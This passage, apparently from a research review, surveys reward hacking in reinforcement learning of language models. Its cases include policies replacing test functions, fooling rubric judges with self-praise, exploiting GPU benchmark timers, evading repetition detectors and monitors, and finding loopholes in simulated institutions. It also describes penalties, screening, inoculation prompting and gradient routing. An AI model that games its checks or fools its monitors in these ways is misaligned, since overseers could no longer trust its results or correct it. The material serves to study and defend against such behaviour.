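| Differencing: add the changes from one step to the next | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Minimum, plus 1 for a correct final answer | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.95 |

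Clipping gives good steps zero reward and weak steps a negative one, so padding no longer raises the total. With differencing, the intermediate scores cancel, as they did in the potential-based bonus that fixed the bicycle, and the total is the last step's score. The number of steps no longer matters, but the policy can still gain a little by ending on an easy remark. Taking the minimum makes the total depend only on the weakest step. All three rules still rank the empty plans above the correct solution, because a plan contains no difficult step to lose points on. The solution ranks first only when the reward for a correct final answer is added.

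Cheng and colleagues compared training on the sum of a process reward model's step scores with training on the minimum. With the sum, the policy learned to discuss problems without solving them, because reasoning steps that set out an approach scored well while attempts at a solution risked low scores. Training collapsed at step 25. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but around step 270 the policy began giving empty or irrelevant replies, such as thanking the user. The process reward model scores each reasoning step without seeing what follows, so it scored a harmless opening remark the same way even when that remark was the entire answer.

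The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Every row except the first two uses the best version saved during training.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 steps | about 30% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

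The paper reports 49.3% for the minimum alone, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3%. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the highest accuracy. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from a single benchmark, so the stability gain is the more reliable result. For agents that carry out long tasks, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) similarly recommends giving credit for intermediate actions only when the whole task succeeds.

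One repair to the calculation led the policy to write its entire answer as a single step. Training compares each answer's score with a baseline, and the repaired version subtracted the average step score of the other answers at every step, which put answers with many steps at a disadvantage. This was a bias in the update, like GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers, and changing the baseline fixed it without changing the process reward model.

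Checking final answers does not prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the combined reward, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the verifier marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. They then used a program to detect repetition and gave the answers it caught a reward of 0, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the program missed.

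### Replacing an overall impression with a rubric

There is no single correct answer to check in creative writing or medical advice. A judge can give an overall mark, but it may be swayed by a pleasant tone or a polished layout. Developers therefore often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt:

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for listing warning signs and 1 for clear organisation. An answer that misses only the warning signs would earn 6 of the 8 points, for a score of 0.75.

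The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics to train its Kimi K2 model on tasks such as creative writing. According to DigitalOcean, a cloud company, the model compared pairs of its own answers for qualities such as clarity and conversational fluency. Two further rules prohibited opening praise and explanations of why an answer is good. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that these rules may favour confident answers. This is plausible, because a judge that checks for self-justification may also mark down an honest caveat. As with length corrections and formatting, confirming this would require training models with and without the rules.

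Later rubric systems instruct their judges not to give credit for confidence alone, which helps only if the judges follow the instruction. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) forbids credit for confident wording, length or polish alone, and *MetaRubric* (2026) forbids credit for "unsupported certainty".

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a rubric judge's bias affects training by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. A small policy exploited the bias in six of eight experiments. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unmodified judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

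The policy discovered some biases by step 68 and others only after more than 400 steps. It tended to find a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Two experiments showed no hacking, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the rewarded behaviour in them was too rare for the policy to find in time. A short trial run can therefore make a biased judge look safe.

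### Good rubric scores, worse answers

Natural biases are harder to isolate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many of those verdicts three stronger models unanimously rejected.

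| Training judge | Medical: newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

About a third of the errors involved criteria with several parts, where the judge gave credit even though the answer met only some of them. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many exploitable errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

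Training the medical policy with the strong judge did not make its answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained policy with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

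The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on answers being correct or avoiding something. Adding claims could therefore earn points even if some were wrong. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the policies with rebalanced rubrics.

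In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make fixed criteria harder to exploit. A requirement such as "well-organised" appears in many rubrics, so a policy can learn to satisfy it by opening every answer with a tidy summary. At every training step, their program ignores a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria. It scores all the answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

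They used a stronger judge to track quality on questions outside the training set. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science questions, the results were:

| Criteria ignored at each step | Highest score | Average late in training | Fall from the peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

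Dropout lessened the decline but did not prevent it. The peaks are close together, so stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. That moment is hard to identify because the training judge's score keeps rising during the decline, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so developers can afford it only for occasional checks.

Rubrics may also state the same requirement more than once. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation and the program drops each with 50% probability, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

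### Which exploits the new grader created

The removal test compares the exploits under the old grader and the new one.

| Replacement | Exploit | Did it beat honest work under the old grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model instead of rules | Symbols, gibberish and stock phrases | No; the rules reject them |
| Several reward models instead of one | Answers that every member overrates | Yes, if the old reward model is a member |
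| Step scores instead of final answers | Padding, plans without solutions, empty replies | No; padding adds nothing and the others fail |
| Rubric instead of an overall impression | Long answers that include more of the listed content | Usually not, if the old judge was strong |

The ensemble's main exploit already worked on the grader it replaced. Withdrawing the ensemble would leave that exploit open and bring back the individual errors that averaging had removed, so it makes more sense to keep the ensemble and look for members with different training data. Model-based verifiers and step scores, however, reward exploits that the old graders did not. Going back to the old graders would remove these exploits, but it would also mean rejecting correct answers or learning more slowly. A better option is to keep part of the old grader, as Huang and colleagues did by applying rules first and Cheng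 and colleagues did by checking some final answers. The added grader still needs testing, since the policy fooled the fine-tuned verifier even when it was part of a hybrid grader.

For rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues came close to running the removal test when they had the same panel judge answers with and without the rubric. The result suggests that the rubric caused the longer answers to score higher. But a developer's old judge may have been weaker than this panel and may have rewarded length anyway, in which case the exploit already existed. Self-praise needs a separate check, because a judge that favors self-praising answers will probably reward them with or without a rubric. In that case, rewriting the criteria will not help unless the judge changes too.

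## Penalties for detected cheating

A developer can also keep a flawed grader and add a monitor, which is a classifier or second model that flags rollouts suspected of reward hacking. The developer must then decide what to do with the flagged rollouts.

### Penalise, ignore or permit

Researchers have mainly compared three responses:

- A penalty subtracts reward from every flagged rollout.
- Screening drops flagged rollouts from the update, so the policy learns nothing from them.
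- Inoculation prompting leaves the reward alone and changes the prompt. During training the prompt requests or permits the hack, and the developer removes those words before release. The hope is that the policy learns to hack when asked instead of learning to hack in general. This needs no monitor during training, but the developer has to know enough about the hack to describe it.

Suppose a correct program earns 3.5 and a wrong one 0.5, and that 16 attempts at a problem produce 4 correct programs, 2 hacks and 10 wrong programs. GRPO then gives each hack the following advantage:

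| Response | Reward for a hack | Advantage of a hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.29 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.5 | 1.29 |
| Screening | Ignored | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

Only the penalty makes the hack less likely. Inoculation prompting reinforces it as strongly as before, but under a prompt that users will never see.

### A test that the policy could replace

These rewards come from a coding task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to solve medium and hard programming problems. The prompt named the function that would test the model's program. If the program defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real test.

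The first experiments with this task, in December 2025, compared all three responses. Each arrangement ran for 200 steps with three random seeds, which change the order of the training problems. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. With the loophole open and no intervention, it found the hack within about 80 to 100 steps and was hacking in 79% of its answers by the end. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also replaced the test.

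With a perfect monitor, which checked each program against the real tests, penalties reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than models trained on the same problems without the loophole, a result the researchers could not fully explain.

Under screening, hacks slowly became more common even though none contributed to an update. The monitor flagged only programs that failed the real tests, so a program that replaced the test but also solved the problem kept its full reward, and training kept reinforcing test replacement. Under penalties, correct programs that replaced the test were still rewarded, but the penalty on each hack also discouraged the habit.

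Inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. Some models rarely hacked after the prompt was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that described the loophole explicitly gave the most protection but reduced coding skill the most.

### False alarms and missed hacks

To see how accurate a monitor needs to be, the researchers randomly reversed some of the perfect monitor's verdicts. Less accurate monitors produced models that were worse at coding. GRPO gives a whole rollout a single advantage, so a false alarm on a correct program counts against the entire rollout, including the reasoning that solved the problem. With a penalty of 3, a falsely flagged correct program gets a reward of 0.5, the same as an incorrect one. Under screening, a false alarm only wastes the rollout. At equal monitor accuracy, screening left models about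 2 percentage points better at coding than the penalty did.

Missed hacks have the opposite effect. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3 × chance of solving the problem − 0.1 × 3

Hacking therefore earns more reward on average on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. The model's average solve rate on these problems was 20% before training, so many of them fell below that threshold. A penalty above 3.75 would make hacking worse than an honest attempt on every problem. However, at a penalty of 4, a correct program that was wrongly flagged would earn −0.5, less than an incorrect program that the monitor did not flag.

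One of the three runs with the 90% monitor broke down, and hacking averaged 15% across the three. A penalty based on a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, prevented hacking in all three of its runs, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking.

The two accuracy figures also measure different things. Each of the probe's runs contained at most three hacks in about 51,000 rollouts, so nearly all the probe's errors must have been false alarms. The 90% monitor also missed one hack in ten, by design. In the run that broke down, a few hacks went undetected at around step 50 and earned full reward, which began to reinforce the behaviour.

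Chance may also have played a part, because the two results differ by only one run. By the same arithmetic, a 70% monitor should have failed more often than the 90% one, since hacking would earn more reward on average than not hacking on every problem solved less than 60% of the time. But no penalised run with the 70% monitor ended above 20% hacking. Comparing average rewards shows which behaviour wins once both are common, but hacking may never become common if a policy's first few hacks are caught.

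A 2026 workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical task and reported that the best interventions roughly matched training without a loophole. It also warned about imperfect monitors and differences between runs.

### The same test with ten seeds

Wong and colleagues later repeated the coding experiment with ten seeds and twice as many steps, and ordinary monitors did much worse. Most runs still ended in hacking, whether the penalty was based on a probe or an AI judge. Coding performance ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors did as well or better. Real monitors make consistent mistakes, so penalties can favour the hacks they miss.

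The successful probe from the first round was trained on examples of this same hack, produced by models that had already learned it, while the later probe was trained on other kinds of misbehaviour. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from three earlier runs and repeated those runs with it, it prevented hacking in all three. It also suppressed hacking with new seeds. So the first result probably holds for a hack that the developer has already seen and collected, but not for an unfamiliar one.

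Penalty strength also involves a trade-off. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty's weight and made it proportional to the monitor's score, the policy gave almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs. They count this as exploiting the monitor. On that reading, the penalty created the exploit, because wrong answers offer no advantage without it.

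Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the original problems led to hacking, compared with 60% of those on an easier set, where the model could initially solve 49% of problems. This fits the earlier point that GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly where honest attempts fail. Doubling the length of the easy runs changed little, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hack. The longer runs were a useful check because *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found that hacking can fade and then return within a run.

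Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems and more sensitive monitors with either a stronger judge or a screened probe. They tried this on two other tasks:

- In medical chat, a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's mistaken suggestion earned half marks. The improved probe and judge each cut this sycophancy by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the half marks.
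- In short biographies, the policy could earn more by adding facts, true or not. The improved judge cut this hacking by 86 points and removed it. The improved probe cut it by only 9, since it caught just 30% or so of the hacks that emerged.

They recommend screening for probes, whereas the first round had favoured penalties. The evidence is mixed, since screening made the biography probe slightly worse and judges gained nothing from it in the coding task. An AI judge used as a monitor can also share the weaknesses of the model-based verifiers in the last section.

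### Countdown-Code

Penalties look considerably better when the monitor can identify every hack. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed such a task in *Countdown-Code*. The policy receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test. A wrong expression can pass only if the policy has changed the problem or the test, so a program can detect every hack by comparing the files with the originals.

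Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. After this, reinforcement learning led a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to hack more than 96% of the time.

They used this model to compare several remedies. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but they had very different effects on how often the model actually solved the problem:

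| Remedy | Effect on honest solutions |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Recovered and kept improving |
| Lenient ban in the prompt | Collapsed to around 40% |
| Strict ban in the prompt | Collapsed to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Hacks removed from the fine-tuning data | Rose to about 78%, the best result |

The two prompts whose runs collapsed both forbade the hack. The lenient one prohibited changing the test file and allowed only legitimate arithmetic. The strict one also banned "any tricks to bypass the math checks" and included a warning that attempts would invalidate the solution. Khalifa and colleagues do not explain the collapse. A developer who tracked only the hacking rate would have preferred these prompts, because they suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did.

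The penalties' success is somewhat surprising, because hacking still earned some reward under all of them. An honest solution earned 1 and a failed attempt 0, so a hack with a penalty of 0.75 earned 0.25. On average, that is more than an honest attempt would earn on any problem that the policy solved less than a quarter of the time. The policy could solve most of the problems, which may be why a partial penalty was enough.

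The benefit also carried over to other programming benchmarks. Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by storing the expected answers. As the penalty increased, this share fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and from 14% to 3% on harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. An AI model identified the cheating, and its judgments agreed fairly well with human ones.

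### What inoculation leaves behind

Khalifa and colleagues' inoculated models hacked almost 100% of the time during training but hardly ever after the inoculation prompt was taken away. The hack counts as a surviving exploit under the removal test because it still earns the same reward as before. Inoculation is meant only to limit the situations in which the finished model uses the hack.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that these limits are often loose. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more broadly. Inoculation prompting largely prevented this in standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the one used in training.

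In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the training data. When the researchers included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training and then removed it, the model almost never did so. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. The results varied widely between seeds, and with a second inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

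These models learned from examples written in advance, whereas reinforcement learning uses the policy's own attempts. To imitate reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate deliberately wrong trivia answers and trained it on them. The original prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar prompts produced none. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also helped in other tests. Inoculation may therefore be safer in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning, but a similar test on another model showed no improvement.

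*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports this problem after moving the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and using an invented word as the cue. Every prompt containing the cue increased misalignment, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a remedy that restores the inoculation prompt in further training and teaches the model to give its normal, harmless answer anyway.

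A different remedy is to leave the inoculation prompt off some examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) ran six fine-tuning experiments on data in which nearly every example combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. They picked out a clean 5%, repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

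Compared with inoculating every example, this method reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts in all six experiments, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. Mistaking a bad example for a clean one did substantial harm, but mistaking a clean example for a bad one mattered little. A developer who adapted the method to reinforcement learning would therefore want a monitor that flags too much rather than too little. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the method only in fine-tuning.

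### Confining the hack to removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a fourth response to a flag. Their method, GRAFT, uses the monitor to choose which weights learn from a rollout and leaves the reward unchanged. It works as follows:

1. The program freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to each layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
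2. The policy attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on. An unflagged rollout updates both. A flagged one updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
3. In separate practice rounds, the policy works with only the retain adapter, preferably on tasks that have no loophole, so that this adapter learns to function alone.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling keeps the total push towards a flagged hack about the same as without routing. A weaker push would make the monitor act as a hidden penalty. GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the group average. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are flagged hacks that earn 1, 2 are honest solutions that earn 1, and 6 are failures that earn 0. The average is 0.625 across all rollouts and 0.25 across the unflagged ones. Using the higher average would give the retain adapter mostly negative updates, which Ward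 and colleagues found made it less stable.

The test of GRAFT on Countdown-Code used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned on data containing some hacks. The monitor detected only one of the three main ways to cheat.

| Training | Answers that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| No intervention | Most |
| Penalty | about 26% |
| Two adapters, but every rollout updates both | about 22% |
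| GRAFT | 1.6% |

GRAFT also raised the share of problems solved honestly by about 16 percentage points, about as much as the best alternatives did. The hacks that remained under the penalty would have earned full reward without it, so they were displaced exploits. In this experiment, GRAFT avoided displacement by continuing to reward the first hack until the end of training. The policy already earned high rewards from that hack and had little to gain from another, so the unflagged kinds never spread.

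That explanation does not cover all the results. Ward and colleagues also trained a tiny model with 135 million parameters on six simple tasks, and on some of those tasks unflagged hacks kept appearing throughout training. Deleting the forget adapter still removed most of the hacking. Perhaps the adapter had learned something common to all the hacks, but the evidence is weak.

GRAFT also has drawbacks. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the intended task. If the policy comes to hack in every rollout, the retain adapter has no honest solutions to learn from. In a version of Countdown-Code where only half the problems could be hacked, inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT.

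The reinforcement learning tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single reply, and monitors with simple fixed rules. A test with a 32-billion-parameter model used fine-tuning and only one seed per method. Above all, Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so their results cannot show how often penalties fail in ordinary training.

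The two studies of Countdown-Code show that the choice of method depends heavily on how much the monitor catches. Penalties reduced cheating while the policy kept improving when the monitor caught every hack, but when it caught only one of three kinds, the penalised policy hacked more often than it had before reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues note that a developer with several monitors can use the trusted ones to set penalties and the others only to select which adapter to train.

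## Closing loopholes one at a time

Few monitors catch every reward hack. When developers discover a new hack, they usually close that loophole and continue training, and the policy keeps searching for exploits under the changed reward. This cycle can repeat for a long time if the fixes don't remove the reason for cheating.

### Seventy-two simulated institutions

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests this with SocioHack, a set of 72 text simulations of institutions such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Of these, 32 use real rules with loopholes that the authorities later closed or restricted. The researchers removed the real amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 simulations contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds. Each round of training works as follows:

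1. The policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules, the scoring system and all patches so far. It then writes six plans for getting a high score. The prompt does not ask for loopholes.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, converts each plan into actions, works out their consequences from instructions that the policy cannot see, and calculates a score.
3. A plan that breaks a patch earns 0. Any other plan earns a bonus plus a rank. The bonus is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not. The rank runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the plan's score compares with the other valid plans in the group.
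4. Gemini writes a patch for each successful exploit and adds it to the next prompt.

After ten rounds on the real rules, the policy had found 61% of the loopholes in the answer key. The same model found 43% when it saw the growing list of patches but its weights stayed fixed, so most of the 18-point difference came from training. Training did not help in the invented worlds, where the policy found 52% of the planted loopholes, while sampling 60 plans from the untrained model found 61%. The researchers suggest the results differ because real rules offer more separate loopholes to move on to.

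### Heavier penalties and other defences

The scoring systems already included penalties. A social media simulation, for example, deducted 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied all these penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed the share of known loopholes that the policy eventually found.

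One likely reason is that a good loophole avoids the penalty. A plan with a 5% chance of suspension loses 5 points on average at the normal setting and 100 at the highest, while a plan that keeps to the letter of the rules loses nothing at either. The reward rule may also have weakened the penalties, because it uses a plan's rank rather than its score. If every valid plan in a group loses points, the one that loses least still ranks first.

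The researchers also tried changing the training method in three simulations, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy:

| Defence | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Less random sampling (temperature of 0.3 instead of 1) | 57% |
| Controlling how varied the outputs are, three settings | 63–73% |
| KL penalty, five weights | 67–73% |
| Resetting the trained weights every three steps | 67% |

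Even the best result is a small improvement, from 70% to 57%. The scores for each simulation are all in tenths, which suggests that each has ten known loopholes, so the drop would be four loopholes out of 30. Making sampling less random also makes the plans more alike, which would slow the search for honest improvements too.

### What the patches left in place

The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the simulations:

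| Simulation | Different loopholes found | Patches added | Step with the best score | Valid plans in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes accumulated throughout, which the researchers attribute to patches that targeted only an exploit's visible form. Airline tickets show how the underlying mechanism can survive such a patch. A flight with a connection sometimes costs less than a direct flight to the connecting city, so a traveller can book the longer trip and leave at the connection. Airlines have responded by requiring checked bags to travel to the final destination and by looking for passengers who skip flights, but neither measure changes the price difference that makes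 skipping a flight worthwhile. In one of the policy's plans, travellers get round both measures by taking only hand luggage and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to these bookings.

Even a patch that closes one route completely can leave others open. Under the original US rules on drug patents, a brand-name manufacturer could repeatedly delay a cheaper competitor by 30 months at a time. The first patch in this simulation allowed only one such delay, as a US law did in 2003. Later patches restricted paying competitors to stay off the market, and then reformulating drugs to extend protection. These were different ways of delaying competition, and all of them had been available from the start, so they count as displaced exploits under the removal test.

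The patches had some effect. The highest scores in three of the five simulations came within the first dozen or so steps, so the later loopholes were worth less. By the last round, nearly every plan broke a patch. But with only six plans per round, one round is weak evidence that the policy could no longer find new loopholes.

SocioHack may also make patching look less effective than it would be in practice, because Gemini wrote the patches and experienced regulators might have written better ones. Gemini also judged which loopholes matched the answer key, although its verdicts agreed with human ones on 93 of 100 examples. The number of loopholes depends on how finely one divides them. The airline run produced 65, but these covered only seven of the ten known amendments. The policy also earned extra reward for beating its previous best score, which encourages more extreme plans than an ordinary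 reward would. This bonus can't explain the whole result, because in the airline run no plan beat the record set at the start.

### A fall in hacking without a patch

When hacking declines after a patch, the patch may not be the cause. Wu and Tang, whose study also appeared as *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the function that tested their programs. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. Nobody told the models to change the tests. Hacking went through three phases:

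1. **Failed hacking, up to about step 10.** The models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new tests too.
2. **Retreat, from about step 10 to step 25.** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded.
3. **Rebound, from about step 25.** They went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail.

The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. If a developer had added a useless patch at step 10, hacking would still have declined for about 15 steps, and the patch would have appeared to work.

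The rebound seems to depend on how much reward the policy can earn honestly. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but the weaker model still went back to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. A patch that wrongly rejects honest solutions might also make the next hack appear sooner.

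A developer can test a patch by training with and without it, and continuing both runs well past the point where hacking rebounds in the unpatched run. Wu and Tang did this for the penalty on internal signs of cheating described earlier. After 200 steps, their two models hacked 99.9% and 78.9% of the time without the penalty, and 24.9% and 15.1% of the time with the best version of it.

### Training models to write fast GPU code

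Developers have run into a series of loopholes while training models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Many use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each come with a working solution in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model must write a kernel that produces the same output faster.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave incorrect kernels 0 and correct ones

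reward = 0.3 + speed relative to the PyTorch solution

A model that copied the PyTorch solution would therefore earn a reward of 1.3. A kernel the model wrote itself could easily earn less. The blog post *Kevin-32B* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the trained model's first correct kernel ran at 0.6 times the speed of PyTorch, earning a reward of 0.9.

The exploits and repairs were:

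| Exploit | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A 7-billion-parameter model copied the PyTorch solution, inherited its code, or used it as a fallback when its own kernel failed | A stronger model with 32 billion parameters, and zero reward for code containing certain PyTorch modules or the words "try", "except" or "pass" | The stronger model wrote kernels for simple operations and left the expensive ones in PyTorch |
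| Leaving the expensive operations in PyTorch | Zero reward for any PyTorch functional operator | The team reports no further exploit |

The displacement in this sequence is the move from copying to partial kernels. Partial kernels would have earned reward from the start, so the repairs did not create the incentive. The evidence for displacement is also weaker than it looks, because the team switched to a stronger model, which might have written partial kernels anyway. The partial kernels could also be called a surviving exploit, since PyTorch still did the difficult computation, but the repair is the same either way.

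Some of these repairs were as superficial as SocioHack's patches. Banning the word "pass" blocks the usual way to write a Python class that inherits everything and adds nothing, but a line of descriptive text would work in its place. Baronio and colleagues fixed another fault more thoroughly. KernelBench ran the PyTorch solution first, and the tested kernel could reuse the memory that still held the right answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass the test. The team ran the tested kernel first, which left no answer to reuse.

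*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AutoTriton, an earlier model. AutoTriton's developers gave zero reward to code without the marker that labels a kernel. The released model still cheated in about 10% of cases on KernelBench's single-operation tasks, sometimes by writing a labelled kernel and never using it. This is a surviving exploit, because avoiding the work already earned reward before the rule, and the unused kernel only disguised it. Liu and colleagues instead record which kernels run and reject code that runs none.

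With this check in place, their model still often wrote a kernel for a trivial operation and left the rest to PyTorch. The share of kernels that at least matched PyTorch's speed kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. The reward explains much of this. A correct kernel earned 1 plus its relative speed, so matching PyTorch earned 2 and a speed of 1.2 earned 2.2. If a trivial kernel that matches PyTorch is certain to be correct, a more ambitious kernel that reaches 1.2 earns more on average only if it is at least 91% likely to be correct. This incentive comes from the reward rather than the check, so removing the check would bring back the unused kernels without encouraging more ambitious ones. Liu and colleagues instead added rewards for writing kernels for the operations that take up most of the running time.

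### Exploiting the clock

The timing method can be a loophole too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found four kinds of exploit in KernelBench:

| Exploit | Response |
|---|---|
| Moving work to a parallel queue that the timer did not cover | Wait for all queues to finish before stopping the timer |
| Returning an object that did the calculation only when the correctness check read it | Check that the output is an ordinary block of data already in memory |
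| Shrinking the task, for example by processing fewer inputs at once | Tell the model to keep the task's settings |
| Storing an old result and returning it for a new input | Tell the model not to store results |

The first exploit appeared in 82 of 250 programs and produced an apparent average speed-up of 18 times. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop it, so the researchers changed the timer. The final model had an average speed-up of 3.1 times and a median of 1.4. GitHub users discovered the second exploit, which the developers' own checks had missed.

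Li and colleagues do not say what order the exploits appeared in, so we can't tell whether closing one led the policy to another. All four would have earned reward under the original benchmark, so no patch created any of them.

They also added defences that did not depend on knowing the exploit in advance. When the reward jumped, a second model examined the code and compared it with the three most similar cases in a database of past hacks. The program also capped each normalised reward at 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The cap would more than halve the advantage of a single success in 16 attempts, whether it was a hack or a genuine breakthrough.

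### When patching seems to settle

Baronio and colleagues' project is the closest to a case where repeated patching stopped leading to new exploits. After the ban on PyTorch operators, they trained the final model for 80 updates and tested it on 100 new tasks, with the same checks for hacking. It produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, up from 56% before training. The average speed of its best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of PyTorch. The known hacks cannot explain these gains because they received no credit. But 80 updates is a short run, and any exploit the checks missed would have counted as a success.

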